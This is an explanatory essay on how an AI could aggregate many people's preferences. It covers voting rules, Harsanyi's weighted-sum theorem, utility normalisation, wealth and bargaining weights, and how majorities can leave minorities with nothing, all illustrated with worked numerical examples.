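# Whose preferences an AI should aggregate: weighted averages, minority and unpopular values, and the claims of the future

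## What it means for an AI to combine many people's preferences

Preference aggregation combines what many people want into a single ranking or decision. Elections do this, as do markets in their own way, and social choice theory studies the methods. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems increasingly take actions that affect more than one person, and, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes, those people will not all agree on how the systems should behave. The usual proposal is to add up the preferences of everyone now alive, giving each person some weight, and have the AI do whatever scores highest. Much of the dispute over this proposal concerns people with rare or disliked values and people not yet born, both of whom stand to lose by it.

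Alphabet's driverless Waymo cars give a small example. During 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that the cars, which used to wait at stop signs and let the other driver go first, had become less polite. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes a product director who says Waymo has been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in the cars, used to avoid them for trips downtown and now takes them. Marc Schreiber was crossing in front of one on foot when it began to accelerate as soon as he was clear, and he preferred the cars when they kept strictly to the traffic laws. Cossette Drossler is torn because she does not want to sit behind a car that makes a full stop on an empty street, but she does not entirely trust it to judge the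 risk of not stopping fully.

No way of driving suits all three. At a crosswalk the car can wait another second or go, and whichever Waymo picks trades some riders' time against some pedestrians' ease. The choice in effect combines their preferences, even if nobody at the company thought of it that way.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a function that takes an input and the stated preferences of the people it affects, and returns an outcome. For a fixed input, this is a social choice function, which selects one outcome from many given everyone's preferences. The definition doesn't require the function to be sensible. A function that always returns person 1's favourite outcome qualifies, and theorists call it dictatorial. A function that returns the same outcome whatever people prefer also qualifies, and it treats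 everyone equally because it ignores all their preferences. Bachmann and colleagues think many present AI systems ignore people's preferences in this way, and suggest it may be seen as an even more extreme form of dictatorship.

So a developer who declines to choose a rule for combining preferences still has one, in the limited sense that the system's behaviour suits some people better than others in a way that outsiders can examine. The developer need not have weighed anybody's wants.

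### Preferences, utilities and weights

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, whether stated, shown in choices or inferred by a model. A utility function represents one person's preferences with numbers, giving larger numbers to outcomes the person prefers. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. Showing how much more a person wants one outcome than another requires a richer scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944, with the formal tools for building one. On such a scale, as with degrees Celsius, the differences between numbers are meaningful, but the zero point and the size of the unit are conventions.

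An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. A weighted sum multiplies each person's utility by a weight, which sets how much that person's utility counts, and adds the results. A weighted average ranks outcomes the same way. Suppose Jeffries gets utility 1 from assertive cars and 0 from cautious ones, Schreiber the reverse, and Drossler one half from either. With equal weights of 1, the two styles tie at 1.5. If Jeffries gets a weight of 2, perhaps because she is the paying customer, the assertive style wins by 2.5 to 1.5. Measuring her utility on a scale from 0 to 2 and leaving her weight at 1 would have the same effect, so a weight means little until somebody has fixed the units. The economist John Harsanyi proved that certain conditions on rational choice lead to a weighted sum, which is a large part of the rule's appeal.

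Most theorists accept the test of Pareto efficiency, which needs no weights. An outcome passes if no alternative would be better for one person without being worse for another. The test rules out waste but doesn't settle conflicts between people. Bachmann and colleagues point out that an outcome can pass even if it is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else. Both styles of driving also pass, since each has someone who prefers it.

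These definitions depend on each person having a preference that can be found, but what people say they want, what they choose, what is good for them and what they think is right can all differ. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that gave her a questionnaire about how she ought to drive would save energy. Baum thinks a case could be made that either method finds her "true" view. Her own good is a separate question, because arriving sooner may be better for her even if she disapproves of driving fast.

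The gap between what people want and what is good for them is wider when they judge their own interests badly. Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, describes a household robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. If the toddler reaches for something, that is evidence that the toddler wants it, but poor evidence that it would be good for the toddler. A robot that puts the toddler's good first is no longer following the toddler's preferences, and somebody has to decide when the robot should put the toddler's good first.

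### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, divides the design of such a system into three decisions. He writes about people's ethical views, some of which do not fit easily into a ranking of outcomes, but the division applies just as well to ordinary wants.

The first question is who has standing, meaning whose preferences count at all. A carmaker might try to avoid disputes over driving styles by letting each passenger choose, but that gives no standing to people outside the car. Baum cites research by Mersky and Samaras which found that the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles varied by 13% per mile depending on their programming, so across a world fleet the people left out would have a good deal at stake. It is hard to decide who has standing in any setting. Elections exclude children, and about a quarter of humanity is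 under 15. Some democracies also exclude convicted felons. Baum also considers standing for animals, future generations and AI systems themselves. If AI systems had standing, anyone able to copy one could keep adding voters until the copies outnumbered everyone else.

Measurement is the procedure for finding out what each of these individuals wants. Researchers describe a person's patience with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit loses value for that person the further off it is. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that found rates from −6%, at which a later benefit is worth more than an earlier one, to infinity, at which a later benefit is worth nothing. Some of that spread reflects what the studies asked about, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to how they asked. If he is right, the choice of questionnaire could decide whether an AI saves for later or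 spends at once. Some of those with standing can't answer a questionnaire at all, so the designer has to choose a proxy for them.

Even when everyone agrees on who counts and what each of them wants, an AI still needs a way to combine those preferences. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

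| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same ballots produce a different winner under each of three voting methods. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked Pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is the cycle that Condorcet described in 1785. Ranked Pairs breaks the cycle at its weakest link, the one-vote majority for A over B, so B wins.

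A weighted sum would break such circles because it counts how strongly people feel, but it requires comparing the strength of one person's feelings with another's. Baum raises a harder case, in which one person holds that nobody may ever pollute to excess, another holds that nobody may ever restrict how people drive, and neither will trade the principle for anything. Taken at their word, both have infinite utilities with opposite signs, so the sum is undefined. The designer can cap the utilities, but this misstates what these people believe.

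A system can also acquire an aggregation rule by accident. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it. Because every message was in effect a vote, the people who wrote most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities that many others did not want to hear.

### Why designers cannot leave the choice to the AI

Baum argues that designers must make these three decisions before an AI can study society, learn what it thinks, and act on that. A consultation can cover the question of who should count, but someone must first choose whom to consult, how to consult them, and how to combine their answers. Baum compares this to the history of voting rights. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. An AI that works out who deserves standing would likewise start from its designers' choice of who has it.

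Society therefore has no single view for an AI to find. There are many aggregate views, one for each way of settling the three decisions, and some would lead an AI to act very differently from others. This weakens two common reasons for consulting the public. The first is modesty. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Seth Baum grants that consultation can reduce how far designers impose their own views, but he denies that it can eliminate the problem. The second reason is a wish to avoid taking ethical positions, and he thinks this argument fails. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025), which argues that combining people's views moves the moral commitments elsewhere, often to where they are harder to see.

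How much the aggregation rule matters depends on how much people disagree. Where measurement finds consensus, as Seth Baum says, the rule makes no difference. One reader replied to Miller's essay that the world could be improved in ways that would please almost everyone, and that an AI could simply make those improvements. Miller doubted that there are many of them. He expects, for example, that people who regard death as natural and good would oppose medicine that extends life. Both could be right, because people may nearly agree about some decisions and disagree about others.

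Bachmann and colleagues suggest using a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advice, to settle questions like whose preferences weigh most. Somebody still has to decide who sits on the council, so this doesn't remove the initial choice, but it makes that choice more public and easier to contest. Baum's argument shows that some starting point is unavoidable, but not that all starting points are equally arbitrary.

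### Where the question arises

Today's language models first combine people's preferences during training. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then use the pooled comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores new answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats these people as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When people really disagree, there is no shared truth to recover, and fitting a single score to their answers aggregates their preferences. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes the same view of language model training in general.

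Companies face the same question when they write rules for how a model should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to let the public influence the company's rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Spec. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The procedure involved all of Baum's decisions. OpenAI recruited people who could read English and showed them prompts its staff had selected, and its internal reviewers decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. The company acknowledges that on some matters no single default will satisfy everyone.

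A later OpenAI project went further and published its arithmetic. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, asked participants what a good answer to a contested prompt should do or avoid. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. The proposed criteria included giving both sides and leaving the user to decide, and also taking a clear, one-sided stance. Participants rated criteria from −10 to 10, and an answer's score is the sum, over the criteria it satisfies, of

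average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4),

divided by the highest total that any answer could reach. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that sixteen people rated 5 on average adds as much as one that a single participant wrote and rated 10. That is a substantial choice about how far numbers should count. Hitzig and colleagues say themselves that theirs is not the only method or necessarily the best one, and they released the data so that others could try different ones.

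The largest version of the question concerns a hypothetical AI powerful enough to decide how humanity's resources are used, perhaps for a very long time. Yudkowsky's proposal for such a system, coherent extrapolated volition, would have it act on what humankind would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The reader of Miller's essay who hoped for changes that would please almost everyone was content for the AI that runs the traffic lights to obey whoever bought it, but worried about one that somebody unleashes to "write its values upon the stars". The stakes are higher with such an AI because nobody could opt out of its decisions the way someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can switch to another chatbot.

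### A hundred people and one resource

A simple example shows what an aggregation rule does in a case like that. A hundred people share a world with one large, divisible resource, such as land. Eighty want it put to use A, say farming, and twenty want it put to use B, say wilderness. Each person cares about how the whole resource is used, not about getting a piece of it for themselves. The AI picks a share *s*, between 0 and 1, that goes to A, and the remaining 1 − *s* goes to B.

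In the linear version, each A-supporter's utility is *s* and each B-supporter's is 1 − *s*. Every unit of resources is worth the same to a supporter, so going from 10% to 20% of the resources is worth as much as going from 80% to 90%.

In the diminishing version, the utilities are the natural logarithms of the same shares, ln *s* for each A-supporter and ln(1 − *s*) for each B-supporter. Each further unit of share adds less utility than the one before. With logarithms, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 1% to 2% is as large an improvement as going from 40% to 80%. The utilities are negative, but only the differences between them matter.

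Suppose the AI moves from an even split to one that gives A 90%. In the linear version, each A-supporter gains 0.4 and each B-supporter loses 0.4. In the diminishing version, each A-supporter gains about 0.59 and each B-supporter loses about 1.61. The logarithm of a side's share falls without limit as the share approaches zero, which is a strong assumption about how much people mind getting nothing.

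The example is set up so that exactly these hundred people count and the AI knows their utilities in units that are comparable between people. This settles the questions of standing and measurement, leaving only the aggregation rule to choose.

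## The weighted sum and where its weights come from

In the example of the hundred people, the AI knows who counts and what each person wants, but it still needs a reason to add their utilities instead of combining them some other way. The best-known reason is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which derives a sum from premises that don't themselves involve adding utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

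The premises are about gambles because most choices have uncertain results. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states the premises for individual and moral judgments, but they also apply to an AI that ranks gambles on people's behalf.

First, each person must rank gambles as expected utility theory requires. She can compare any two gambles, and her preferences never go in a circle. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both gambles does not change which one she prefers, a condition called independence. No outcome is so bad that she would refuse even the tiniest chance of it whatever the reward. This last condition excludes the two people in Baum's example who would not trade their principles about pollution and driving for anything. Someone who meets all four conditions behaves as if she gave every outcome a utility and chose the gamble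 with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The AI's ranking must meet the same four conditions. It must also satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the AI must rank it at least as high, and if somebody also finds it better, the AI must rank it higher. The principle is called "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the gambles will turn out.

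An AI that satisfies all this ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Mongin (1994) writes the result in one line as

u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b,

where u is the utility function of whoever decides for the group, uᵢ is person i's, and aᵢ is the weight on person i. The constant b makes no difference to any choice.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each one's scale can run from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 0.6 to Ann, meaning that she is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise. Suppose also that a strawberry is worth 0.8 to Bob. On the AI's scale, coconuts for both score 0 and bananas for both score 1. Let *w* be the AI's score for a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and *v* its score for the reverse. If Bob gets a coconut whatever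 happens, the choice between the apple and the gamble affects only Ann. The AI must then be indifferent too, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob score 0.6*w*. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann score 0.8*v*.

We can find the score for pleasing both of them by comparing two coin flips. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both flips, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry, so neither minds which flip the AI uses. The AI must therefore be indifferent too. This means half the score for pleasing both must equal half of 0.6*w* plus half of 0.8*v*, so pleasing both scores 0.6*w* + 0.8*v*, which is a weighted sum with weights *w* and *v*.

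The premises require only that the two weights be positive and, on this scale, add up to 1. With weights of 0.5 each, an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob score 0.7, which beats a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, at 0.5. With weights of 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob, the scores are 0.62 and 0.9, so the second option wins. An AI could use either pair of weights and satisfy every premise. A designer who accepts the theorem knows to add up the weighted scores, but still doesn't know how much each person should count. Harsanyi's 1955 version required only that the AI be indifferent whenever everyone was, so it also allowed zero and negative weights.

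The proof also assumes that good and bad outcomes can be given to each person separately. That is impossible in the example of the hundred people, where a single share *s* affects everybody. The theorem still holds, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, but the weights are no longer unique. The eighty A-supporters have identical utilities, so moving weight from one of them to another doesn't change any decision.

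### Fairness and welfare

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that independence may suit a person deciding for herself but not one deciding for others. Suppose Ann and Bob need the same medicine, there is only one dose, and the AI gives them equal weights. Giving the dose to either of them scores 1, and a coin toss between them also scores ½ + ½ = 1. Diamond thought the coin toss better than giving Ann the dose, because it gives Bob a fair chance, but a weighted sum cannot rank it higher. Hilary Greaves reports in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Amartya Sen had similar doubts about applying expected utility theory to society's ranking.

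In a 1975 reply, Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He thought that people who decide for others should, if anything, be more rational than they are in their own affairs. His defenders can also count the unfairness as part of the outcome. If Bob minds losing the dose more when no coin was tossed, then losing it with a toss and losing it without one are different outcomes with different utilities, and the sum can favour tossing the coin. But the independence axiom rules out very little once an outcome may include how the AI reached it. Diamond's objection also still stands if Bob minds both ways of losing equally.

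The LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition. It recommends dropping any extra term for equality that conflicts with the axioms, arguing that the axioms are rudimentary and the intuition for equality is untrustworthy. Diamond's example makes this hard to accept, because the independence axiom rests on intuition too. The post is more convincing when it warns that intuitions about distributing goods may not apply to distributing utility. If people gain less utility from each further unit of a good, a plain sum of utilities already favours spreading goods around.

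Sen, and later John Weymark, raised a different problem, that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of well-being. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, and Sen saw no reason why they should measure how well a person's life is going. Suppose one policy gives two people 5 units of well-being each, and another gives 10 to one and 0 to the other. Total well-being is 10 either way. But if a person's utility is the square root of her well-being, the utilities add up to about 4.5 for the equal policy and 3.2 for the unequal one. An AI that maximised the sum of utilities would then give priority to the worse off, whereas a utilitarian would consider only total well-being.

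Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who give this example, agree with Sen that Harsanyi needs the further premise that people are neutral about risks to their well-being. On this premise, a sure amount of well-being is exactly as good for someone as an even chance of double or nothing. The philosopher John Broome, who has done much to popularise Harsanyi's work, finds this premise implausible at first sight.

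Harsanyi replied that Sen wanted to act as a utilitarian without using the word, and called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but she defends him anyway. She argues that "well-being" did not pick out one exact quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to make it exact using gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend the theorem differently. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and assume that it extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then yields a weighted variant of the original utilitarian sum.

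The dispute matters less for an AI whose job is to satisfy preferences. Sen agreed that if society's choices obey the axioms, the numbers that represent them are a weighted sum of the individuals' numbers, but he denied that this sum measures welfare. A designer who adds up such utilities should still know that people's caution about gambles partly determines how much they are counted as gaining from each extra unit of a good.

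### Fixing the unit

Greaves grants the critics one point. Even if these utilities measure well-being, Harsanyi's premises lead only to a weighted sum of it, because utility scales have no natural unit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare Alice's preference between coffee and tea with Bob's between beer and vodka. Their utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. Whoever chooses the units for the two functions gives the claim a meaning and also sets the weights.

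Harsanyi wrote in 1955 that a rational and impartial person acts as if she had compared people's utilities, just as a rational person acts as if she attached probabilities to hypotheses, even where the evidence is thin.

A designer could try to make everyone's utility scale equal in some measurable respect. Range normalisation gives each person the same difference in utility between their best and worst outcomes. Variance normalisation gives each person's utilities the same variance, which is their average squared distance from that person's mean.

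| Use of the lot | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Sum after range normalisation | Sum after variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| Pool | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| Playground | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scales already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation doesn't change them and the pool wins. To equalise the variances, the AI divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is about 0.43 for Ann and 0.50 for Bob. This stretches Ann's scale more than Bob's, and the theatre wins. Bob's standard deviation is the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1 because he likes half the options and is indifferent to the rest. Ann's is smaller because she cares about little except the theatre, so most of her utilities lie close together.

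Range normalisation and variance normalisation could both be described as "one person, one unit". Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance normalisation because they think it comes closest to giving everyone an equal say. Their main subject is a person torn between moral theories, where the arithmetic is the same. For example, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony and the best is ten billion happy lives. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad on the first theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the second. Sophie is then not allowed to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

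Sen doubted that any rule of this kind is uniquely fair. Setting everyone's worst outcome to 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1 looks just as even-handed as setting everyone's best outcome to 1. Sen's alternative would pick the theatre over the pool, by 0.95 to 0.55. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it because it gives unequal influence to two scales that are mirror images of each other.

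The weights can also depend on which options are listed. Removing the playground, which was not going to win under either method, makes variance normalisation put the pool ahead of the theatre by 2.23 to 2.17. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any method that rescales afresh for each decision can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. They would rather normalise once, over everything a person might ever have to choose between, but they admit that this is much harder in practice. People also have a reason to misstate what they want. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no Pareto-efficient normalisation is immune to lying unless it makes somebody a dictator.

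### Intensity and wealth

An AI could instead give more weight to people who feel more strongly. It would then need evidence other than choices between gambles. One old proposal is to count the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe, a more sensitive person would then gain more from the same rise in income. In the extreme case, a single person with enormous feelings, whom philosophers call a utility monster, would decide everything. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that someone might shrink the monster's scale out of fairness, even while believing that the scale is accurate. A designer can therefore think that Ann feels things ten times as strongly as Bob and still refuse to give her ten times the weight.

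Markets measure how strongly people feel about something by what they will pay for it. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, notes that this distorts the result because the wealthy may pay a lot for something they care little about. Some economic models of climate change also give more weight to the wealthy. They divide the world into regions and search for the climate policy that maximises the weighted sum of the regions' utilities. Since an extra dollar adds less utility the richer a person is, equal weights would lead such a model to recommend moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal.

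Modellers prevent this with weights named after the economist Takashi Negishi. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the procedure. Modellers first run the model with equal weights and no trade or transfers between regions. They then calculate how much utility an extra dollar adds in each region, set the region's weight to the inverse of that number, and run the model again. An extra dollar now counts the same in every region, so moving money between regions no longer raises the weighted sum.

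Suppose one person has an income of $50,000 a year and another has $1,000, and utility is the logarithm of income, a popular choice in these models. Moving $100 from the rich person to the poor one lowers the rich person's utility by 0.002 and raises the poor person's by 0.095, a large improvement in an unweighted sum. Because an extra dollar adds fifty times as much utility for the poor person, the Negishi weights are 50 for the rich person and 1 for the poor one. The weighted loss is then 0.100 and the weighted gain is 0.095, so the transfer lowers the weighted sum. The modeller Alan Manne described such weights as each region's "dollar voting rights".

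One defence of the weights is that, under certain conditions, they locate the outcome that competitive markets would reach, which is Pareto-efficient. Modellers also regarded large transfers between regions as politically unrealistic. Stanton replies that the modellers are inconsistent, because their models treat an extra dollar as worth less to richer people when comparing the present with a richer future, but not when comparing rich regions with poor ones. Stanton adds that hardly any users of the models know about the weights.

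The choice of weights affects which climate policy comes out as optimal. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, ran the RICE climate model with Negishi weights and then with equal ones, ruling out transfers in both cases. With a single carbon price for the whole world, equal weights raised the 2025 price by about 15%. When richer regions could have higher carbon prices than poorer ones, total emissions were 21% lower than under Negishi weights. The higher world price was mainly due to Africa, the poorest region in the model, which has the highest damages from additional warming and the fastest population growth. The best world price for Africa alone would be more than twice the Negishi one. Lang also shows that equal weights could lower the price if damages and costs were distributed differently.

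Climate change and climate policy themselves redistribute wealth, so it is also unclear which distribution the weights should preserve. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026), in *Coase Meets Negishi*, show that different property rights, from a right to pollute to a right to no pollution, justify different weights. So even a designer who wants to preserve the existing distribution of wealth has to decide who owned what to begin with.

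### Bargaining power and accurate beliefs

Weights can also come from negotiation. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider two parties, such as two countries, that might share one AI instead of racing to build their own. They prove that every Pareto-efficient plan for the AI maximises some weighted sum of what the parties expect to get from it. Agreeing on such a plan therefore sets weights, even if neither party mentions them. A party that would do well without a deal can hold out for a plan that suits it better, which amounts to a larger weight.

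Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, but people don't. Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can then fail to produce a plan that everyone prefers. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get utility 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet to an even split, but no pair of fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

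A Pareto-efficient robot starts with whatever weights the parties agree on, then multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot observes. Say Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave that a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so the products are 0.45 and 0.05. Only their ratio matters, so we can rescale them to 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1. With these weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it evenly scores 20 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so the robot gives it all to Alice. If a second event then happened to which Alice had given 0.9 and Bob 0.1, her weight would rise to about 0.99. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the two people share all their beliefs, because both weights then shrink by the same factor at every step and their ratio stays the same.

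The robot trusts Alice about the colour of cakes, but it also gives Bob's wishes less weight in everything it does afterwards, including decisions that have nothing to do with cake. It could take Alice's word on matters of fact and still give Bob's wishes equal weight.

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, whereas an even split would have given him 20, so he might want to reopen the deal. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties stay willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave the case in which the parties keep some control over the AI for later work. Bob could unplug a household robot, but if the AI were too powerful to unplug, he might have to live indefinitely with a bet he made while misinformed.

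Critch does not recommend the rule himself. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, he said that an AI of this kind settles a little bet at every time step, so the weight of someone with inaccurate beliefs "goes down and down and down". He fears that somebody will simply run the formula, and that people will sign up because the plan looks good to each of them beforehand. When Filan suggested that the stock market also rewards those who know more and that most people accept it, Critch pointed to Occupy Wall Street. He thinks such bets make people more willing to share an AI than to fight over it, but treat those who joined with false beliefs unfairly. He would like the parties to share information, which would leave them with less to bet on.

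Another option is to stop honouring agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs. Greaves mentions an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve no such deference. Alice and Bob both want the bet only because they disagree about the colour. An AI that used its own probabilities could keep the weights equal and cut the cake in half, but Alice and Bob would both have voted against that plan at the outset. The plan still seems better when the AI is powerful and the losers cannot leave, because no one's claim to a share of the future should depend on how well they predict.

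### Changing who and what goes into the sum

All these ways of setting weights take the people and their preferences as given. Baum argues that anyone who wants to steer an AI of this kind can change both. A designer can give standing only to allies, or measure people's views with loaded questions. A designer can also pick whichever ethically defensible rule is most likely to produce the result he wanted. Choosing between range and variance normalisation after seeing Ann's and Bob's scores would be a small example of this.

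Outsiders can do it too, after the designer has settled the rules. In the hundred-person example, the eighty who want farming could kill the twenty who want wilderness. An AI that serves everyone now alive would then find unanimous support for farming. Harsanyi's premises would not rule this out, because they apply to whichever people the AI counts. Baum imagines one country that spends its money on AI research and another that spends its money on weapons. The first builds a powerful AI and, with good intentions, designs it to follow the values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI serves the survivors.

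Baum expects the general prohibition on murder to limit such killing, though a state might be tempted if the AI were powerful enough. Milder methods are already familiar from politics. White Americans, including members of the Ku Klux Klan, used violence to keep Black Americans from voting, and some governments have tried to raise or lower the birth rates of particular groups. Where AI systems themselves have standing, copying software would increase a group's numbers faster than raising birth rates.

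A designer could remove the motive for future killings by counting the population as of a fixed date, but this would not correct for killings before that date. Baum gives the example of Indigenous peoples, who tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do. They would make up a much larger share of humanity if genocide had not reduced their numbers, so an AI that counts only the living gives their values correspondingly less weight.

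Some changes to the inputs are acceptable, such as teaching ethics, which alters what people value, or the campaign for women's suffrage, which altered who counted. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. Baum argues that they cannot get it from society's aggregate values, because the standard helps determine those values. The law may forbid the killings, but in an authoritarian country the law may not reflect what the public wants. A designer who wants the AI to discount what the eighty gained by murder needs a moral view that does not depend on the preferences of the people left alive.

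## What averaging does to a minority

Suppose nobody tampers with who counts or what people want, and all hundred people in the farming and wilderness example have a weight of 1. The twenty who want wilderness can still end up with none.

### Solving the example

In the linear version, where every unit of land is worth the same to a supporter, the weighted sum is

80*s* + 20(1 − *s*) = 20 + 60*s*.

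This score increases until *s* reaches 1, so the AI gives everything to farming. An even split scores 50, a split of 80 to 20 scores 68, and farming everywhere scores 80.

Giving the minority more weight doesn't produce a compromise. If each B-supporter has a weight of *w*, turning all the land from wilderness to farming changes the sum by 80 − 20*w*. This is positive for any weight below 4, so the twenty still get nothing. At exactly 4, every division scores 80 and the AI has no reason to prefer one to another. Above 4, the twenty get everything and the eighty get nothing.

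In the diminishing version, the AI maximises 80 ln *s* + 20 ln(1 − *s*). Giving farming a little more land raises the first term at a rate of 80/*s* and lowers the second at a rate of 20/(1 − *s*). The two rates are equal when *s* = 0.8, so farming gets 80% of the land and wilderness gets 20%. Giving B-supporters extra weight now increases wilderness's share gradually. Wilderness gets a third of the land if each B-supporter has a weight of 2, and half if each has a weight of 4.

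Other utility curves lead to different allocations. The table shows how much land goes to wilderness when everyone's utility curve has the same shape. In the table, *x* is the share of land that goes to the use a person supports.

| Utility | Minority weight 1 | Minority weight 2 | Minority weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (linear) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| √*x* | 6% | 20% | 61% |
| ln *x* | 20% | 33% | 56% |
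| −1/*x* | 33% | 41% | 53% |

The more quickly people's gains diminish, the closer the AI comes to an even split and the less the weights matter. Whether a minority gets a share therefore depends on the shape of people's utilities as well as their weights. With logarithmic utilities, the split happens to be proportional to the number of people on each side. The Nash bargaining rule would choose the same split in the linear version if everyone got nothing without a deal. Maximizing a sum of utilities does not generally produce a proportional split.

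The two sides' utilities can also have different shapes. Suppose the eighty have logarithmic utilities and the twenty have linear ones, on the scales used so far. An extra 1% of the land is always worth at least 0.8 to the eighty together and only 0.2 to the twenty together, so the twenty get nothing. If the shapes are swapped, the twenty get 25%, because they would mind so much having none. A minority whose members value the last hectare of wilderness only as much as the first doesn't have this protection.

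On Harsanyi's approach, the designer can't simply pick the utility curve that favors the twenty B-supporters, because its shape depends on how they actually choose between gambles. A B-supporter with linear utility is indifferent between half the land for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing. One with logarithmic utility would refuse any gamble with a chance of getting nothing.

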